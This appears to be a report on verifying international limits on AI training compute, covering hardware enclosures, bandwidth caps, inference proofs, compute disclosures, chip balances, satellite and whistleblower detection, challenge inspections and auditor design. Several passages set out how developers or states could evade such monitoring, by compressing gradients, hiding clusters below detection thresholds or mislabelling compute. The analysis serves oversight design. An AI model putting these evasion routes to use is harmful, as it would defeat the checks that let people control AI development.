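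The tap may capture enough to expose the model itself, so the device that reads the captured data has to keep secrets from both sides. One design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small processor beside each AI chip inside a sealed enclosure that destroys the secret keys if someone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) looks for a way to record all of a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. If such a method works against a determined state, it would remove one of the larger obstacles.

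A simpler measure is to limit how much data can leave a group of chips. Training across many groups means exchanging gradients at nearly every step, while running a finished model (inference) sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. Suppose the chips produce a million tokens a second, which requires 4 megabytes a second at 4 bytes per token. The gradients for a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, so sending them once at that rate would take almost six days, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

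An auditor can check a limit on network bandwidth by inspecting and monitoring the cables, without seeing any code. But the limit rules out large training runs at the site, so it suits an agreement to stop training better than an audit of how much training took place. Developers could get around it by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a rough guess that developing training methods that work around tight network controls would take at least a year, unless AI systems speed up the research.

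Power meters reveal the least to the auditor and provide the weakest evidence. Power use shows roughly how hard the chips worked, and an engineer can use that to estimate how many operations they performed. In Baker and colleagues' sensor-based layer, the auditor re-runs samples of the declared work, then compares the declared total with the total implied by the power readings. Detecting a small violation requires a very accurate estimate. A 5% error on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the MIRI draft's limit for a whole run.

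Telling training from inference by power use is harder still. Scher and Thiergart think it is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise the work. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could record the pattern of power use for each known kind of work.

### How soon the technical methods could be ready

Estimates of how long the technical tools as a group would take to develop are fairly close. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post about a proposed US–Chinese agreement, gives one to two years for technology to monitor declared data centres. Its author had recently recommended grants to organisations developing that technology, so he knows the work but also has a stake in it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests about a year for the network measures. Both estimates assume serious effort,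 and neither is a forecast of when governments will make that effort.

The shorter estimates also tend to assume that states will tolerate some loss of secrecy. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, sceptics argue that countries will accept only methods that protect their secrets, and that no such method will soon be robust against a hostile state. The article argues that governments could nevertheless start, by having inspectors pick out the jobs that use the most compute and audit what they are for. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

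Governments can check training runs fairly soon if they let foreign inspectors look closely, or they can wait for a method that reveals less. The choice depends on how much they fear the other side's AI compared with the loss of their own secrets. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty signed now would mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay shut. The technical tools would then allow the data centres to reopen.

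### Proving which model gave an answer

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it trained a model as declared while keeping the model, code and data secret, and the verifier would not have to repeat the training. *OVIG* reports that such proofs remain too costly and difficult for routine training of large models.

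Progress has been faster with inference. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic, working with the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare, released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters, which fixes them without revealing them. It can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed model generated it.

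The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 with 24 processor cores can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 18.8 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds.

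Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. No provider would prove every reply, but an auditor could choose one in a thousand at random after the provider had sent it, and ask for a proof. At the 72-fold figure, this would add about 7% to the provider's chip time.

The team wrote formal proofs that the protocol is sound, but Anthropic does not promise that the research paper, the formally checked version and the running code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand. The prototype could still be useful to an auditor, but a state would want that comparison done before relying on it.

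FlashProve helps an audit by letting testers confirm that the model they evaluated is the one customers use. It does not show how the developer trained that model. A developer could exceed every training limit, commit to the resulting parameters and still produce valid proofs for the model's replies. Proving training would take more work, because training involves calculating and applying gradients as well as running the model. Even if the ratio of 72 carried over to training, proving the 146-day run would occupy 1.44 million H100s for 146 days.

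Inference proofs could support a different kind of agreement, in which monitored chips may run only approved models. Checking inference alone could support a global pause, since any training on those chips would be a violation. It would not help with an agreement that allows some training, which is the kind that an audit of training compute assumes. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers it arguably harder to check that training stays within agreed limits, but warns against putting most technical and political effort into checking inference alone.

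### Showing where a company's compute went

The methods above test whether a particular piece of work took place as declared, whereas compute allocation disclosures start from everything a company's chips did. Lifland (2026) proposed these disclosures on 10 November in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. Dean and Larsen published a detailed procedure a week later.

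Lifland argues that an audit restricted to training runs would miss much of what drives progress. If companies delay their large runs but keep improving their methods, capabilities could jump once the runs resume, and competitors might steal the methods in the meantime. He would therefore also limit the compute used for AI research, including the experiments that come before a large run.

Dean and Larsen propose a workload log in which an entry for research lists the owner, code, datasets, chip type and time, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that the work started. An entry for customer use lists the account, the model and the number of tokens, and includes the transcript unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it. Because an AI agent can start further jobs itself, an auditor could not trace those jobs to the project that caused them without the links.

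The way a company weights hours by chip type can change the result considerably. Suppose it uses 100,000 hours on H100s for research and 100,000 hours on newer chips for customers. Research accounts for 33% of the total if one newer chip counts as two H100s, but 25% if it counts as three. Either ratio may be defensible, since a chip's advantage depends on the task. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios.

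Next, people and AI systems classify each job by whether it makes AI more capable. They count any job that does, even if it also improves safety. In the example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, other research 4%, misuse monitoring 4% and idle chips 7%. The remaining 2% went to serving customers in exchanges that the company later used for training, which brings the capabilities share to the 66% mentioned earlier. Generating attempts in reinforcement learning counts as capabilities work when it helps improve a model, which settles a question that the MIRI draft leaves open.

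Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to make the classification hard to exploit. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They reject the simplest rule, which is to count all of an AI company's work, because it would leave companies no room to use spare compute for safety research or outside customers. They also exclude activities that use little compute, which makes the rule easier to apply, though a small experiment can still produce an important idea.

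Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the shares every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each company would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. By the sampling formula, if 10% of the compute in this class were wrongly labelled, the 30 descriptions would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If 1% were wrongly labelled, the chance would be 26% for a single disclosure and 98% over half a year of disclosures. A reader would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from a short description.

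According to Lifland, a third-party auditor has to establish that the compute it can see is divided as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Better logs help the auditor check the division, but not whether other compute exists.

Dean and Larsen's error figure of about 6% assumes stronger auditing than this baseline, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. The figure is an estimate based on their own argument about how the proposed additional measures would perform, and a trial at a real company could produce a very different one. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

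An error of 6% could matter even for a broad limit on research. Dean and Larsen discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of compute. They roughly estimate that such a cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration of AI progress by AI systems themselves) by a year. If the 6% refers to total compute and all of the error goes in one direction, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows, which would weaken the slowdown considerably.

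Disclosures need no new chips or sealed enclosures, so companies could start them sooner than most technical checks. Dean and Larsen would first put them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or under a regulation with stronger penalties. A false statement would then carry legal risk, so a company's board would have reason to check the figures before the auditor does.

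## Looking for undeclared chips and training runs

An auditor could check every declared run correctly and still miss a violation, because a developer can use undeclared chips to break a limit. Baker and colleagues argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose an auditor would expose a false declaration 95% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A careful cheat would use the hidden data centre, and improving the checks on declared runs from 95% to 99% would not help. This holds if hiding a data centre is not much more expensive than making a false declaration.

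Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden facilities will be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Yet two of the eight proposals they compare, including Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, list no measure for this search.

### Building an inventory of chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for chips first and data centres second. They cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who start from buildings would visit many that contain no AI chips. Developers may also be able to train one model across many sites, each too small to stand out. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

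The inventory starts with factory output. Sales records then show who bought the chips, and customs data show which ones legally crossed a border. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through a supplier with traceable records. Foreign inspectors might see only a sample of these records.

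A sales record does not show where a chip is now, so inspectors also have to check chips in person. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, countries could begin such visits almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. By the formula used earlier for training segments, if 1% of the registered chips are missing, 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice and random timing for inspections, to prevent cover-ups. However, this sampling tests only the chips on the register.

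Several servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it messages and measuring how long it takes to answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of that server. This is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not which building it is in. As with other signed statements from chips, a state that extracted the secret key could fake the answer. A sealed add-on device such as FlexHEG could protect the key. However, Scher and Thiergart expect production and installation to take a year after development, and engineers could fit the device only to chips that inspectors had already found.

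### A worked chip balance

The auditor can combine these sources in a balance. The table shows invented figures for one country, in H100-equivalents, each with a standard error (the typical size of a mistake).

| Entry | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Made or imported | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Exported | −300,000 | 6,000 |
| Scrapped | −30,000 | 6,000 |
| Counted at declared sites | −650,000 | 3,000 |
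| Unexplained remainder | 20,000 | about 13,500 |

The auditor can convert the remainder into training compute to see how much it matters. By the machine-based formula, one H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so the 20,000 unexplained chips could support a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is 2.5 times the threshold in the California and New York laws and 250 times the MIRI draft's limit.

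But the chips may not exist, because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers and includes the errors in all of them. If those errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 13,500. A country that had declared all its chips would then show a gap of 20,000 or more about 7% of the time. Nuclear inspectors draw up similar balances for uranium and plutonium, and states have disputed the results.

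With errors of this size, the auditor could be fairly confident that chips were missing once the gap passed about 27,000, enough for 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A balance could reveal a hidden project on the scale of the largest known models, but it is far too coarse to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 80 H100s could reach in a year. To enforce a limit that low, the auditor would need to track individual chips by serial number from the factory onwards, so that it could identify which ones were missing.

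The real figures are much rougher than those in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but do not claim that one exists. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year.

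### Satellite images and power data

Large data centres are easy to see from above. Analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They can also follow construction over time and use building permits to find an exact address. Electricity records help because a data centre draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power this way, so an unusual reading can justify a site visit but doesn't prove a violation.

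Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking other countries at different cluster sizes. The table combines two of their ratings with the time each cluster would take to complete a training run, again assuming 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Satellite and aerial images | Power data | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | 7 hours | 29 days |
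| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Not useful | Not useful | 10 months | 80 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten also put the dividing line at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts (MW). They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and those near that level are hard to tell from ordinary commercial buildings.

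Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for satellites is based on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer (2025) tested a program that classifies images of buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If somebody is, they say, an auditor cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think a state could probably hide 5,000 chips, and that looking for data centres may be effective above about 50,000.

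Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the compute limit. A developer would need about 8,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, which is close to the size at which satellites become useful. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, satellites would miss most of the clusters that could reach it. Detection will also get harder as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing speed per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold the equivalent of over 25,000 H100s after two years.

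Even when a site is visible, the auditor may not know who is using its chips. Many AI companies rent their compute, and the arrangement for a given building is sometimes secret, as Epoch AI notes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In the same article, Epoch AI points out that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing speed of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly calls them a complementary layer.

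### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A hidden project still needs staff, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 287 people does so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94%. With 30 people it is 26%. This assumes people decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that chooses them for loyalty and watches them closely. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, and expect it to fall if AI systems take over more of the engineering. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, and rate them very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 H100s.

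The web version of the MIRI draft, published by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, protects whistleblowers who report hidden chips or prohibited training in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as family members at risk. States must prevent retaliation, and any confidentiality agreement that forbids such a report is void. Other member states must offer asylum and safe travel documents. Mistreating a whistleblower is a violation of the treaty.

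These terms would help an engineer at a private company that is deceiving its own government. They would help less when the government runs the hidden project, because it would already be breaking the treaty and could stop the engineer from leaving. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, so that a potential whistleblower would not have to arrange contact alone.

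Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody intends to report one, because a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to follow many of them. Their draft proposes interviews to enforce its limits on research and would allow a researcher's home state to oversee the interviews. That could protect researchers from harassment, but few would admit to a secret government project with an official listening.

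National intelligence agencies need no cooperation from the suspected state, and they have decades of experience. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But other countries cannot easily check such information, and may suspect the agency that supplied it of having its own motives.

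The web version of the draft sets up a division to receive intelligence from member states. It also forbids member states to interfere with each other's "national technical means", such as satellites, or to deliberately hide things from these systems. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a database of 33 arms control treaties and found precedents for both bans only in bilateral treaties, with ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment.

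### Challenge inspections

A tip or satellite image usually raises a suspicion that someone then has to check by looking inside the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access from those that need the suspected country's approval. A treaty can give that approval in advance by creating a right to carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site.

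In the web version of the MIRI draft, any member state can request an inspection, and the Executive Council can propose one based on its own staff's analysis. Either way, a majority of the council (eight of its 15 members) must approve, and no single member can block it. The host country then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from the treaty body or a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

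Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The treaty body keeps lists of approved people, so this need not cause delay. The draft does not specify who takes the requesting state's place when the council acts on its own analysis. If the same majority rule applied to the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, both the United States and China would have to approve, so each could block an inspection of its own territory.

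The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, though the council can change the number by majority vote. If one of 100 equally suspicious buildings in a country contained a hidden cluster, inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding it in the first year. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit on training compute in three days. Inspections are therefore most useful when a whistleblower or an intelligence agency has already narrowed the search.

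The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member state request a challenge inspection, and makes one harder to block than the MIRI draft does. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection needs eight votes to start, so a suspected state would only have to persuade enough members to abstain.

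An easy procedure is not enough if no state wants to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. The right to an inspection may still be useful when unused, since the threat of one may deter some violations and states may settle other doubts privately. But this reluctance is a serious concern for AI, because the states with the most chips are themselves great powers.

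Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that unusual compute data would lead to an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. The trigger level would have to be chosen carefully. In the chip balance above, an honest country would set off a trigger of 20,000 missing chips about 7% of the time, and one of 27,000 about 2% of the time. A gap in the balance also does not show where the chips are, so inspectors would still have to work out which site to visit. A recount and fuller access to sales records might be a more practical response.

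### Chips outside the inventory

Millions of AI chips were already in use before any regime could register them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. At 40% utilisation, the lower figure would support 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and the higher figure ten times as much, so the starting figure in China's balance would be very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to account for existing chips only once, when the agreement begins. The old chips would eventually wear out, but better training methods would make them more useful in the meantime.

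Records from Nvidia and TSMC do not cover China's own chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today because they would be too large and complex. Measuring the output of known factories is harder. If outsiders learn that a factory processed 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each, it could have produced anywhere from 240,000 working chips, if 40% work, to 360,000, if 60% do. That difference is several times the error in the whole balance above. Inspectors inside the factory could settle the number by counting finished chips, but China would have to admit them. Scher and colleagues propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. China is unlikely to accept this while it depends on its own factories to replace chips that the United States will not sell it.

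States outside the agreement have no duty to declare chips or admit inspectors. The web version of the MIRI draft encourages members to help detect dangerous AI activity in those countries but does not require it. Export controls could keep the number of chips there small if members enforce them. Otherwise, the balance can be falsely reassuring, because it treats an exported chip as explained even if nobody has counted it on arrival. If a third of the 300,000 exported chips in the example went to non-members, they could support 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, five times as much as the unexplained remainder.

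## Choosing the auditor and writing its powers

All of these checks depend on who carries them out. If American officials alone counted the chips in American data centres, China would have little reason to believe the total, but if Chinese officials counted them, the companies that own the chips would worry about what else the officials were recording.

The table compares five kinds of auditor by their usual arrangements. The kinds can overlap, since a private firm may also place its staff inside a company.

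| Auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What it may see | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival state's inspectors | Their own government | Their own government, though the host can often reject individuals | The sites and items the treaty lists | Their own government |
| An international secretariat | The member states | A council of member states | Declared sites and records, and suspected sites if the council agrees | The council |
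| A national regulator | Taxpayers, or firms through fees | The government or legislature | Whatever national law lets it demand | The government and, in part, the public |
| A private audit firm | Usually the company it audits | The company | Whatever the contract allows | The company first |
| Evaluators embedded in a company | Donors or the company | The company, by ending their access | Most internal systems, with exceptions | The company and, after redactions, the public |

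### Rival inspectors, regulators and private firms

States have sent inspectors to each other's weapons plants before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This model helps because a worried government believes its own people. But the inspectors at Votkinsk could do much of their work at the gate, because a missile has to leave on a vehicle. Inspectors of a training run need to look at code and data, which a rival's engineers would remember.

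A national regulator can use the law to demand records that a company would rather keep private. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. According to The Decoder, he wants a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, similar to the US agency that certifies aircraft. His proposal concerns what models can do, but an agency with those powers could also ask for chip logs. Other countries would still have little reason to trust its conclusions, because it would answer to a government that may want its own companies to win or be running a secret project itself.

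Private firms have staff and can start quickly, but the company they audit usually pays them. Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still damage a partnership it wants to keep.

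### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. They received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

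The last exception would hamper an audit of training compute. Architecture presumably includes the number of active parameters. Without that number, METR could not estimate a run's size from the model and would have to rely on the number of chips and how long they ran. METR might also be unable to publish the result, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

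Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms are better than those Anthropic gives some other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The terms also improve on some of METR's own earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

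METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how redaction works in practice, though it came from a separate project that began before the embedding. METR had access to internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

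METR could also disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that could veto reports might have suppressed that finding.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also uses these in its own research, so a company that disliked a report could hurt METR by withdrawing them. Social ties are another concern. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to make friends with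 the staff and find it harder to criticise them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Working inside a company therefore need not prevent useful supervision. But unlike banks, which can't choose or remove their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them.

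### What arms control agreements have used

Agreements between states offer a longer record of who does the inspecting. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements among several states, the parties inspected each other in 20 of 38 mechanisms (53%), a body created by the treaty did so in 10 (26%), and an existing outside body in 8 (21%).

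Institutional bodies (those created by the treaty or brought in from outside) accounted for 9 of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are in conflict. This is plausible, since an accusation from a neutral body is less provocative than one from a rival. But 13 mechanisms is a small number, and a treaty can contain a right to challenge that nobody uses.

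Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" and preparing an international inspectorate for the longer term. The recommendation to start with government-to-lab oversight does not follow from the data, because a bilateral treaty has two governments inspecting each other, while government-to-lab oversight has one government inspecting a company under its own laws. The better argument for starting with companies is that a government can do it without waiting for a rival to agree.

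Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same database but recommend a new international inspectorate, modelled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. They consider bilateral exchanges insufficient for AI. They also find that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. An audit of compute would need similar monitoring, because a visitor sees only what the chips are doing that day.

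Both analyses came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and they differ on whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 or 33 treaties. The mechanisms are also not independent examples, since there are about three per treaty, and a few treaties between Washington and Moscow could account for much of the bilateral figure. The database leaves out failed negotiations, and a count of mechanisms cannot show which kind of inspector caught more violations.

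### The agency in the MIRI draft

The web version of the MIRI draft, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes an international secretariat. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. The Conference of the Parties would include every member state, with one vote each, and would meet at least once a year. It would set policy, adopt the budget and elect ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats.

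The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, does the auditing. It starts with seven divisions, including one for tracking chips and one for checking how operators use them. The council appoints the Secretariat's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The council also decides on renewal, so a Director-General who wants a second term has a reason to avoid offending council members. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

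The draft gives each council member one vote and nobody a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds, and so does exempting activities such as medical AI from the training limits. If all fifteen members voted, the five permanent members could not block a two-thirds decision by themselves, because the other ten would be two-thirds of the vote.

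However, the council needs ten members present to meet, so any six could block its decisions by staying away. A suspected state with a seat would need five allies to prevent a vote on inspecting its territory. Members could fix this by letting the council proceed with fewer members if a second meeting also lacks a quorum. They would have more trouble persuading the United States, China and Russia to join an agency in which smaller states can outvote them.

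Member states would fund the agency through compulsory contributions based on the UN scale, with a floor and a ceiling. On the UN's 2025–2027 scale, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. If the agency used the same shares, either country could remove about a fifth of the budget by withholding its payment. A reserve, or contributions paid several years ahead, would better protect the agency.

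### Why access and secrecy conflict

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. They did not resolve this or other disputes, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept rather than results of the science.

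A simple calculation supports him. Suppose instruments had recorded 20 suspicious events in a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 35% chance. If five of the 20 had been tests, the chance of finding at least one would have been 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. Whether three inspections were enough depended on whether a single secret test mattered, which seismologists could not decide.

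Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set compute threshold before starting it. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, and undeclared runs above the threshold would be prohibited. National laws would require companies to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A secretariat governed by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would request managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The agreement would provide warning without capping what either side could build. Daley accepts that it would appeal only to countries that do not expect a temporary lead to become permanent.

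His main claim is that better monitoring also exposes more sensitive information. The same data centre may serve customers, researchers and the military. An inspector who learns enough to check a training run may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips or where its bottlenecks are. A rival can also store the records and extract more from them as its analysis, including analysis by AI, improves. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

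The timing of reports shows how hard the balance is. Suppose the operator of 20,000 H100s reports how much of its chips' work goes to training and how much to other uses. Daily totals would let the other country see when each run starts, pauses and ends. Quarterly totals would hide most of this. But at 40% utilisation, the site could complete an undeclared run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half, using only 1.6% of its work for the quarter, which an auditor could easily mistake for measurement error.

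The usual reply is that inspectors can check a claim without seeing everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover sensitive displays and log off its computers, and inspectors can choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In a data centre, they could count racks and read serial numbers with the screens switched off. Cryptographic checks, such as the hashes described earlier, can lock in a training log's contents without revealing them, so the auditor needs to see only the segments it chooses to check.

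Daley accepts much of this. He asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He points to recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown this would work for a whole regime against a hostile state. Even a perfect cryptographic protocol limits only what that protocol reveals, and a rival can combine its results with satellite images and job advertisements.

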